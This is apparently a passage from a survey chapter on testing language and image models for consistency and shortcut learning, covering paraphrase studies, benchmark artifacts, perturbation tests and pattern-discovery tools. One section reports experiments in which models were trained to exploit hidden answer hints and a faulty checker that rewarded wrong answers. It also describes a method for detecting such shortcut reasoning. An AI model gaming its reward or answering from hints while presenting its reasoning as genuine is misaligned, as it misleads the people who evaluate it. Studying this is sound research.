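Memorisation could explain the fall on GSM8K, but so could faulty paraphrases. Five people checked about 1,250 pairs of original and reworded questions. Their judgments agreed with the automatic filters on 98.0 percent of pairs from TruthfulQA, but on only 92.4 percent from GSM8K. A paraphrase of an arithmetic problem can easily lose a condition or change what a number refers to. If rewording changed the question in the other 7.6 percent of GSM8K pairs, a perfect model could lose up to 7.6 points of average accuracy. That is enough to account for the whole fall, and it would explain why strong models lost about as much as weak ones.

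In a stricter version of the test, GPT-5 also had to approve each paraphrase. This raised agreement with the human checkers to about 97.7 percent. The share of GSM8K problems on which GPT-4.1's original and majority results differed fell from 3.1 to 2.0 percent. The share fell from 2.7 to 1.4 percent for GPT-4.1-mini but rose from 17.7 to 18.8 percent for the smallest Qwen 3 model.

Faulty paraphrases may thus have caused a third to a half of the disagreements for the two strongest models in this comparison, and few or none for the weakest. The estimate for the strong models is rough, since 3 percent of the GSM8K sample is only about 30 problems. With GPT-5.4-mini as the second judge, GPT-4.1's figure fell only to 2.7 percent, even though about half of the paraphrases were removed.

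Faghih and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because real users vary their wording more than the paraphrases do. This is plausible for weak models. But when a model rarely changes its answer, even a small share of faulty paraphrases can account for much of the measured inconsistency, so its true inconsistency may be lower than the reported figure.

### The same patient in different words

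Software that measures how similar two sentences are can rate "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" as almost identical, though they mean opposite things. Alkaeed and colleagues therefore checked their paraphrases of medical questions more strictly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, MedQA and DiagnosisQA, in ten ways each. One version replaced clinical terms with everyday language, for example, while others expanded abbreviations or reordered the sentence.

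Three models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another compared each rewording with the original. A rewording passed only if at least two of them judged that each version followed from the other. Two language models and a clinician then reviewed the 1,776 that passed. The clinician re-examined those the language models had rejected and reinstated eight. After this review, 1,761 rewordings remained.

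The researchers tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. They took the most probable of the five answer letters as the model's answer, so random sampling could not affect the result. Depending on the model and the collection, an average of 7 to 17 percent of the rewordings changed the answer. The reliability gap, which is the share of questions that a model answered correctly in some versions and incorrectly in others, was between 15 and 37 percent.

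The reliability gap is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because a model that gets most questions wrong in every wording has a small gap. On MedQA, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had the smallest gap, 15 percent, but it got only 29 percent of the original questions right, when blind guessing would get 20 percent. A biomedical version of Qwen 3 had the largest gap, 37 percent, and was also the most accurate model, at 72 percent.

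Medical training did not reliably make models more consistent. Most comparisons between a medical model and its general-purpose counterpart showed no statistically significant difference in how often the answer changed. The kind of rewording mattered more. Reframing the question was among the most disruptive changes, and so was replacing clinical terms with everyday language, particularly on MedQA. Expanding an abbreviation or making an active sentence passive usually had less effect. Patients and doctors describe the same symptoms in different terms, so sensitivity to everyday language could matter in practice.

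Alkaeed and colleagues ran the models in compressed form, with parameters rounded to save memory. When they repeated the test without compression for eight models on both collections, the reliability gap was smaller in 13 of the 16 comparisons. For Llama 3.1 on DiagnosisQA, the gap was 12 percent without compression and 20 percent with it, so some of the measured inconsistency came from the compression. Hager and colleagues had earlier tested versions of Llama 2 on 2,400 clinical cases and found effects of 8 to 50 percent from phrasing and 5 to 18 percent from the order of the information.

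### Easy questions that need sixteen right answers

These studies mostly tested small or older models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the strongest available in November 2026. It used questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 prompts, some with pictures, form 136 families, each with one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but need the same reasoning.

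Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it gives 16 right answers, four to each of the four prompts. The researchers sampled six answers per prompt. This standard is demanding because even if five of the six answers to a prompt are right, four chosen at random will all be right only a third of the time.

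The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of prompts correctly on a single try, but their average score for whole families was 85.8 percent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4 percent, and the lowest among the 18 models was 18.6 percent. The top five solved every family at least once, so they lost credit because they were inconsistent, not because they could never solve some kind of question.

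If the errors were independent, a model with 97 percent accuracy would get all 16 answers right only 61 percent of the time (0.97^16). The actual average of 85.8 percent is much higher, so wrong answers must cluster in a few families. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster too. Its accuracy on a single try was 97.8 percent, which would give a family score of 70 percent if errors were independent. At that accuracy, about 72 of its 3,264 sampled answers were wrong, and they were concentrated enough that most families had no errors. For users, this means that a model with an average error rate of 2 percent may fail far more often on a small set of tasks.

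Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers across the benchmark. Faisal reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31 percent, and miscounted objects another 23 percent. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text and symbols. One plausible explanation is that reasoning can correct a calculation error but cannot recover a detail the model failed to extract from the picture.

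The family score combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may give different answers to the same prompt, or it may solve one variant reliably and fail another. The failed variant might just be harder, for example because it has more objects to count. The score does not show how much each kind contributes.

The benchmark also does not estimate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues excluded every original question that five models from earlier in 2026 all answered correctly on each of four tries. The benchmark can still include questions that those models nearly always solved. With 20 tries in total, a question that each model gets right 99 percent of the time has about an 18 percent chance of being kept.

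People also miss some of the questions. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 percent, less than the best models. They answered once rather than 16 times, so their score is little evidence of how consistent people would be on the same test. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made significant progress on the benchmark in the six months before its release.

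### Producing an example and then judging it

A tester can also check whether a model applies a concept the same way when producing an example as when recognising one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for an example or a non-example of a concept. They then showed each model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example of the concept. The 32 concepts came from literature, game theory and psychology, and included slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy.

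The researchers' incoherence score is twice the share of cases in which the model's judgment did not match what it had meant to produce. The score is 0 if the two always match and 1 if they match only as often as they would by chance. Reported scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.64, although the lowest overall score for any one model was 0.03.

| Model | Incoherence score | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
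| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.19 | 9.5% |
| o1-mini | 0.16 | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.13 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.09 | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |

The two models with the lowest scores, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were trained to reason before answering. But general ability does not explain the ranking, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the leading models of 2024 and scored much worse than several others. All nine models are now old, and the scores describe the field in early 2025.

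A mismatch proves that the model made at least one mistake, but not which one. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme, so the mistake was in its writing. A person who can recognise a sonnet but can't write one would produce the same kind of mismatch, although Mancoridis and colleagues argue that nobody who could explain a rhyme scheme so clearly would fail to follow it like this.

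A model with low incoherence may still have the concept wrong. In a related test, DeepSeek-R1 misclassified about a quarter of the examples of concepts it had defined correctly. Yet it was coherent in 98 percent of cases when it judged its own examples, so it may have applied some wrong ideas consistently. Similarly, the later study by Mancoridis and Hitzig found more repeated medical mistakes among models that agreed with themselves.

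### Why a changed answer need not mean a shortcut

A shortcut can make a model answer two versions of a question differently, but so can a faulty paraphrase or chance.

Suppose a model samples its words at random and gets a certain question right 90 percent of the time in either of two wordings. If a tester asks once in each wording, one answer will be right and the other wrong 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the wording has no effect. To measure the effect of the wording, the tester has to compare this figure with how often the results differ when the same wording is used twice, or turn the randomness off, as Faghih and colleagues did. When a model in *Humanity's First Exam* gives different answers to an identical prompt, no pattern in the prompt can explain the difference.

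Chance has less effect on averages. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) gave eight models an 18-item psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Each model took it ten times, and its scores varied little between runs. Telling the models that they were an AI agent or a philosopher did not shift scores on any of the four scales. This is evidence that models can be stable under small changes of context. But each scale combines between 5 and 15 answers, so changes to individual answers could cancel out, just as gains and losses do in an accuracy score.

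The scoring method can also make a difference in wording look like a gap in knowledge. Many multiple-choice tests calculate the probability a model assigns to the exact text of each option and count the most probable option as its answer. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so both had access to the same knowledge. On a set of science questions, the English model with 1 billion parameters scored 71.6 percent and the Spanish one 66.3 percent. When the models had to write out their answers, the English model scored 33.1 percent and the Spanish one 33.2 percent.

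Janeiro and colleagues then gave every option up to six wordings and used the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. The differences between English and Spanish models fell below 1 point. In another experiment, they gave extra wordings only to the right answers, and accuracy rose by 8 to 14 points. They take this as evidence that the benchmark's wording had hidden many answers the models had learned. But six chances at a high score make an option more likely to beat options with only one, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. The first experiment is fairer because it gave every option extra wordings.

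Even with valid paraphrases, careful scoring and no randomness in sampling, rewording a question can change the answer because the model was close to undecided. Suppose rewording shifts the log-odds of the right answer over the best wrong one by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. If the log-odds average 0.2, the model will choose the wrong answer in about 34 percent of wordings. If they average 2, it will do so in about 0.003 percent. The shifts are equally large in both cases and favour no particular wording. They change many answers in the first case only because the model has weak evidence for the right one.

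This would fit Faghih and colleagues' finding that the reliability gap is widest for models of middling accuracy, which presumably have more questions near the borderline. It would also fit the effect of compression on the medical models. Rounding a model's parameters disturbs its calculations slightly without teaching it a new rule, yet it made most of the models less consistent.

A shortcut should affect answers more regularly. If a model relies on some feature of the wording, adding that feature should push its answers in the same direction on many different questions, including new ones. The sentence structures that Shaib and colleagues planted had this kind of effect, because using a structure from another relation lowered the score across a whole set of sentences. Everyday language disturbs medical models more than abbreviations do, but this is weaker evidence of a shortcut. The models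 may rely on clinical vocabulary, or everyday wording may just be harder to match with what they have learned about the disease.

Stable answers don't rule out a shortcut either, because every version of the question may contain the spurious pattern. Alkaeed and colleagues reworded the medical questions but left the answer options and their order unchanged. Models can exploit patterns in the options alone, such as right answers being more detailed than wrong ones. A model that always picked the most detailed option would give the same answer to every version of a question in this test.

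## Tests that change what the answer depends on

Unlike rewording a question, which should leave the answer as it was, removing the part of the input that determines the right answer should change the model's prediction. If a classifier still predicts "cow" after someone has cut the cow out of the photograph, it must be using something else, such as the meadow.

One unchanged prediction proves little, because a model that has to pick a label will sometimes pick the same one by luck. Testers therefore damage many inputs and compare the model's accuracy with chance. Accuracy above chance means that the model can still get the answer some other way. It may be using a spurious pattern that survived the damage, but it may also be using general knowledge or a memory of the test item from training.

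### Answering without the premise

Many of these tests use natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it, or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, so it could not check them against the premises. It still chose the right label for 67.0 percent of the test items in SNLI, a large collection of such pairs, and 53.9 percent in MultiNLI, a more varied one. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35 percent.

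The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. Workers often wrote a contradiction by adding a negation, so the word "not" hints at the label whatever the premise is. For the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the contradiction is "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". Workers often wrote a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose, and the one for this premise says that the woman sells the sticks to provide for her family. The instructions may have encouraged this, since their neutral example had puppies running "to catch a stick".

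The classifier's score shows that the clues exist, but not that stronger models use them. Gururangan and colleagues tested three models that were given both the premise and the hypothesis. The best one correctly classified 93.4 percent of the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7 percent of the others. The gap suggests that it used some of the same clues. But a model that used only those clues would have failed nearly all the other items, so this one must also have learned a good deal from the premises.

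Hypotheses written by language models contain similar clues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers given only these hypotheses also scored well. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models may write in similar ways.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested whether models assume that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. Their test set, HANS, contains pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the words match but the second sentence does not follow from the first. They trained four models on MultiNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time. On most kinds of pair where the assumption fails, the models were right less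 than 10 percent of the time, while guessing would get 50 percent. BERT was never right when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

The training data provided little evidence against the word-matching rule. In MultiNLI, 2,158 examples support the rule and 261 contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, so a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation while still relying on the first.

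Scores near zero are more informative than scores near 50 percent because they show that the models nearly always answered "entailment" instead of guessing. They do not quite prove that the models relied on matching words. Every hypothesis in HANS uses words from its premise, so a model that answered "entailment" to any unfamiliar kind of sentence would get the same scores.

Later models did better. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive pretraining, on MultiNLI. When the hypothesis used the premise's words in a different order and did not follow from it, BERT scored 9.5 percent and RoBERTa 80.5 percent. RoBERTa scored only 30.2 percent when the hypothesis was a continuous piece of the premise but did not follow from it, as with "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors".

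A contrast set applies a similar idea to an existing test item. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) uses small manual edits that typically change the right answer. For example, "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor". If the tester changes the premise to "The actor was paid by the judge", the conclusion no longer follows. This pair tests equivariance, since a model that only matches words gives the same answer both times and gets one wrong.

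### Removing the nouns

These early tests mostly used models that researchers had trained on the task. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight large language models, including several from 2026, alongside smaller models trained on the task. They damaged the sentences in up to 19 ways, such as shuffling the words or deleting every noun. Deleting the nouns turns "The doctor was paid by the actor" into "The was paid by the". People find many such items difficult or impossible to label.

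They compared MultiNLI, usually shortened to MNLI, with ANLI, whose writers had to produce hypotheses that fooled strong models. That requirement leaves less room for clues like "not". Models start from different accuracies on the two benchmarks, so the researchers measured the share of above-chance performance that survives:

R = 100(s_pert − c)/(s_clean − c)

Here s_clean is the score on intact sentences, s_pert is the score on damaged ones, and c is the score expected by chance, which is 33.3 percent for three labels. R is 100 if the damage doesn't lower the score and 0 if the score falls to chance. RoBERTa, for example, scored 87.8 percent on intact MNLI items and 72.8 percent without nouns. It kept 39.5 of its 54.5 points above chance, so its R is 72.

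| Model | MNLI accuracy, intact | MNLI share kept without nouns (R) | ANLI accuracy, intact | ANLI share kept without nouns (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8, 27 billion | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
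| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

The models that answered directly kept 36 to 72 percent of their above-chance performance on MNLI and 14 to 29 percent on ANLI. Size made little difference, since the two versions of OLMo 3 kept nearly the same share on MNLI.

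Damaged sentences also push language models towards giving the same answer for every item. With nouns removed from the sentences, Muse Glimmer gave the same label to 96 percent of MNLI items, up from 63 percent. Raw accuracy then understates how well the model can still tell items apart. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis corrected for this where they could obtain the model's score for each label. They subtracted each label's average score over all items, then picked the label with the highest result. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this correction raised the share kept on MNLI from 22 to 49 percent.

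Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as large a share on ANLI as on MNLI. Reasoning may have made it less dependent on the clues in MNLI, but the evidence is weak. It answered only 400 items per task, so its MNLI share has a standard error of six or seven points. Neither Grok 4.7 nor Mistral Large 3, which had the next smallest difference between the benchmarks, returned label scores, so the researchers could not correct for either model's preference for a particular label. If Grok 4.7 favoured one label as strongly as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, the correction could have raised its MNLI share considerably.

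### Telling shortcuts from memory

MNLI is old and widely copied, so a language model might recognise a damaged item from its training data. If so, damage should reduce accuracy less on items the model has seen. OLMo's training data is public, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a closely related version of it for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found the premises of 72 percent of items in the first round of ANLI, but only 21 percent in MNLI. The models did worse on ANLI, even though they were more likely to have seen its source texts.

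They also compared the items whose premises their search had found against the remaining items, in 80 combinations of model, benchmark and type of damage. The difference was statistically significant in seven combinations, when about four would be expected by chance, and it went in both directions. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, but it does not rule it out because the search could not detect rephrased copies.

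If models rely on clues in the hypothesis, they should lose less accuracy on items that a hypothesis-only classifier can solve. On MNLI, this was true of the three language models that kept the most accuracy without nouns. The larger OLMo 3's accuracy fell 7.5 points less on the solvable items than on the others. The advantage reversed when the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never". The other five models did not show this pattern reliably on MNLI.

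A cleaner test needed items that no model could have seen. The researchers took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them. Some hypotheses followed MNLI's instructions and examples, while others followed instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended label, and the researchers dropped any item with a disagreement or a reported problem. This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 written to avoid the clues. Another 52 items paired sentences from the first and current versions of new articles, bringing the total to 368.

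Memorisation cannot help with any of these items, but the clues can help with those in MNLI's style. When the nouns were removed, all eight language models kept more on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75 percent) than on the others (37 to 57 percent). When only nouns and verbs remained, all seven models tested kept less on the MNLI-style items (42 to 59 percent) than on the others (62 to 74 percent). The eighth model, Grok 4.7, did not take the second test. Without nouns, it kept 50 percent on the MNLI-style items and 42 percent on the others.

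The reversal is the strongest part of this evidence. The items without clues had longer hypotheses, which might explain why models lost more on them in one test, but it is hard to see how length could explain both results. Most items had a label from only one volunteer, and no volunteer was a native English speaker, so the exact percentages are less certain than the direction of the results.

However, the known clues do not account for everything that survives. On average, the eight language models kept a share 13 points higher on the MNLI-style items than on the items without clues, but 29 points higher on MNLI than on ANLI. ANLI is harder, so some of the larger loss on it may be unrelated to clues in the hypothesis.

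General knowledge can also keep a model's accuracy high when the evidence is removed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave five language models yes/no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, and withheld the passages that contained the evidence. The models kept 64 to 89 percent of their above-chance ability to separate "yes" questions from "no" questions. A classifier trained on the wording of the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably knew much of the biology already. Relying on that knowledge is a fault if the model is supposed to report what the passage states, but not if it is supposed to give the right medical answer.

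Success on a damaged input also doesn't show how a model handles an intact one. The language models scored 93 to 98 percent on intact items without the clues, so they can draw the inference. They may also draw it on ordinary MNLI items and use the clues only when the nouns are missing.

### Hiding the suspected shortcut

A tester can check whether a model uses a spurious pattern by removing that pattern from intact inputs and leaving the intended one in place. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) applies this test to an image model trained to list the objects in everyday photographs. Nearly all the training photographs of tennis rackets also showed a person. When the researchers covered the people with grey boxes, without covering the racket, the model's prediction about the racket changed 63 percent of the time.

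Some of the changes may be caused by the grey boxes themselves, which are unnatural. Unedited photographs avoid this problem, and in those the model detected 86.6 percent of rackets when people were present and 41.2 percent when they were not. However, a racket lying on the ground may be harder to recognise than one in a player's hand. Because the two tests agree despite having different weaknesses, they are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

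In one photograph, the researchers also removed the intended pattern by hiding the racket and leaving the player. The model still predicted a racket. A saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence a prediction, could have led a viewer to think the model was ignoring the player in that photograph.

Plumb and colleagues repeated the edit for about 2,700 pairs of objects and found 29 in which hiding one object changed the prediction about the other at least 40 percent of the time. Some of these patterns were negative. For example, the model treated a cat as evidence that there was no tie in the picture.

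The training data alone would not have revealed which patterns the model used. People appeared in 54 percent of the photographs with toothbrushes and in 54 percent of all photographs, yet the toothbrush prediction depended on people. The researchers also built training sets that varied the correlation between two objects. For five of 13 pairs, the model largely ignored even a very strong correlation. They conclude that a correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to learn a spurious pattern. The claim that it is not sufficient is well supported, but the toothbrush case is weaker evidence that it is not necessary, because a grey box over a person also hides the hand and the mouth, which may go with toothbrushes much more closely than people in general do.

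### From errors back to their causes

Nobody can list every pair of objects that appear together in training data drawn from much of the web, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 wrong answers that GPT-4o gave to multiple-choice questions about pictures. They had GPT-4o suggest which errors a spurious pattern might have caused, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these suggestions. In one kind of case, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine and the model answers that the weather is rainy.

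For each case, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected pattern and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the case if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate when the pattern was present. This left 124 spurious patterns.

All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the original pictures. They got 15.3 to 37.9 percent right, while guessing would be expected to get 40.7 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they got 64.0 to 85.5 percent right. The scores on the original pictures fell below chance partly because of how the researchers chose the questions. Every original picture had already misled GPT-4o, and models trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores do not describe the best models of late 2026.

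The comparison between generated pictures is stronger evidence because it varies the suspected cause. But with only ten pictures of each kind, chance has a large effect. A model that is right 70 percent of the time with or without the pattern would show a drop of at least 30 points in about 11 percent of cases. With three such models making independent errors, at least one would show that drop in about 30 percent of cases. Of the 194 cases, 124 (64 percent) passed, far more than chance would produce, but some of those 124 patterns may still be false alarms.

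Yang and colleagues then trained two models on some of the patterns and tested them on others. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Accuracy on original pictures with unseen patterns | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Original pictures | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated pictures with the patterns | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

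Yang and colleagues suggest that the model learned a general skill of ignoring distractions, and that its accuracy on ordinary questions fell because it had been relying on shortcuts there. But the model could instead have learned a new shortcut, which is to avoid the obvious answer. In every generated training picture, the answer that the most prominent feature suggests is wrong. Avoiding that answer would help on unseen patterns of this kind and hurt on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. The gain from the original pictures is smaller, but it came without a loss on ordinary questions.

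### Removing a hint

In a language model, the suspected shortcut may be a hint in the prompt. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, studied models with 3 to 4 billion parameters that write out their reasoning before answering. For example, they told a model that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number, which was correct. They then removed the hint and asked again. If the model was right with the hint and wrong without it, they classed the first answer as shortcut reasoning.

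The researchers used the same test on models trained to exploit a less obvious hint. During training, each mathematics problem had its own answer as its question number, and the model received a reward for correct answers. In a third setting, the automatic checker was faulty and also rewarded any answer divisible by 5. The prompt contained no hint to remove, so they re-marked the same answers with a correct checker.

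One example shows why the results need careful interpretation. In a class of 93 students, 70 take mathematics, 54 take a foreign language, and everyone takes at least one. The task is to find how many take only mathematics. With the hidden hint, the model subtracted 54 from 93 in a roundabout way and correctly answered 39. Without the hint, it again worked out 39, but then wrote that 28 would fit "typical problem constraints" better and answered 28.

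The first answer is shortcut reasoning by the researchers' definition, but the model could evidently do the calculation. After training on problems that always contained a hint, it seems to have looked for one even when there was none. The test shows that its final answer depended on the hint, but not that the reasoning it wrote with the hint was fake.

As with reworded questions, chance can produce false positives if the model samples its answers at random. A wrong hint makes the test stricter, because the model is unlikely to give the hinted number by accident.

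Zhang and colleagues also tested a way to detect shortcut reasoning without asking the model twice. They interrupted the reasoning after each step, forced the model to begin its answer, and measured how far its probabilities had concentrated on a few possible next words. The model tended to have high confidence early when it took a shortcut. On mathematics problems with the professor's hint, a randomly chosen shortcut answer scored higher on this measure than a randomly chosen honest one 78 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent by chance. On programming problems, it did so 64 to 71 percent of the time.

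### Finding patterns nobody suspected

The tester usually has to suspect a pattern before removing it. Ravuru and Srivastava designed UNMASK to produce the suspicions automatically. It has a language model propose patterns, then checks whether each one predicts a label in the data and whether a trained model depends on it. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. This produced 625 candidates.
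2. The system merges duplicates and repairs or discards programs that do not match their descriptions, which left 172 patterns.
3. Statistical tests find patterns that go with a particular label, and a separate part of the data has to confirm each result. The system then ranks the survivors and keeps the top ten.
4. For each pattern, the system checks examples that contain it but have a different label. If the trained model wrongly predicts the associated label more often there than on examples without the pattern, the pattern goes on to the last step.
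5. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the sentences. The program checks that the pattern has gone, and a second language model checks that the relation is the same. If the edits lower the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one the model uses.

The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows five of them. An odds ratio of 3 means the odds of the label are three times as high when the pattern is present.

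| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Average fall in the label's probability | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.5 | 15.0 points | Both models |
| The hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 11.1 points | Both models |
| The hypothesis contains a negation | Contradiction | 2.9 | 7.9 points | Both models |
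| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 6.7 points | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 7.4 points | Neither model |

The first row provides the evidence that HANS lacked. Removing shared words made the models less likely to answer "entailment", so the overlap itself influences them. The pattern in the last row has the highest odds ratio of the ten, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its result as proof that a strong correlation in the data need not affect the model. They may be right, but the average fall was as large as for some confirmed patterns. The pattern occurs in only 1 percent of contradictions, so there may have been too few examples for a clear result.

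Faulty edits limit how small an effect the method can detect. In a check of 100 accepted edits, six had changed the correct label. A perfect model would drop the old label on those six, which could lower the average probability it gives the old labels by up to 6 points. The 15-point fall for shared words is well above that, but falls of 7 or 8 points are only slightly above it. RoBERTa's predictions moved by less than 3 points for three of the contradiction patterns, which suggests that faulty edits usually contribute less than the maximum.

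On MNLI, UNMASK mostly found patterns that researchers already knew about, which is a useful check of the method. It found less familiar ones in a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless. Besides mentions of race, religion and sexual orientation, these included frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot". Removing insults had the largest effect, about 66 points, but insults are probably not spurious in this task, since they are much of what makes a comment toxic. Someone still has to decide whether a model should use the patterns that UNMASK finds.

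RewardBench 2 is a collection of answers labelled as preferred or rejected, which researchers use to test the models that score answers during training. In one part of it, the preferred answers were more likely than the rejected ones to name a house from Harry Potter (odds ratio 3.6). Few people would have thought to test for this pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute it to the topics that happened to be in the data, and they did not check whether any model relies on it.

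### What an edit can miss

An edit seldom changes only one thing. In one of UNMASK's examples, the hypothesis is that no temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form "because no one knows this construction style". GPT-4o changed this to say that they "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". The program counted the negation as removed because "cannot" is not on its list of negative words. A model that responds to negation in general would still respond to the negation in the rewrite, so the test would underestimate the model's reliance on negation.

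The same problem makes a negative result harder to interpret. On film reviews, UNMASK found lists of words that predicted the verdict, but removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success for the method, because words like "bad" express what the task measures and so are not spurious. But an edit that keeps a review unfavourable has to express the criticism in other words, which BERT can use just as well. The result therefore shows that BERT does not depend on the particular words listed, but not how much it depends on single words in general.

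Hiding one shortcut at a time can also miss shortcuts that substitute for each other. If a model detects tennis rackets by either the player or the court, hiding only one may change nothing because the other remains. A tester would then conclude that the model uses neither. UNMASK reduces this risk by removing, by default, all the confirmed candidates that occur together in an example, but the measured effect may then come from any of them.

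Each method also misses some patterns. Plumb and colleagues could hide only objects that someone had outlined in the photographs, and considered only pairs of objects that appeared together in at least 25 training images. UNMASK can find only patterns that a short program can recognise, which excludes most differences of topic and style. Yang and colleagues began with wrong answers, so their method cannot find a shortcut that gave the right answer on every question in their source benchmarks.

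## Studies that train the same model many times

Researchers can also test consistency by giving the same input to several copies of a model. They train every copy with the same data, architecture and procedure, and change only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, mainly the initial parameter values and the order of the training examples. If the copies score alike on an i.i.d. test but differ on an o.o.d. test, the training data did not determine how a model should treat the new cases.

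Random variation in either the initial parameters or the order of the training data is enough to make copies of a model differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of a 300-million-parameter language model for each source of variation, and five for both together. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did.

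### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do about equally well on an i.i.d. test but behave differently elsewhere.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. While few people have caught the disease, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts determine this difference but not β or D separately. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2. But the share of people infected at the peak, which is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R with R = βD, is 30 percent for the first pair and 4.5 percent for the second.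 When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

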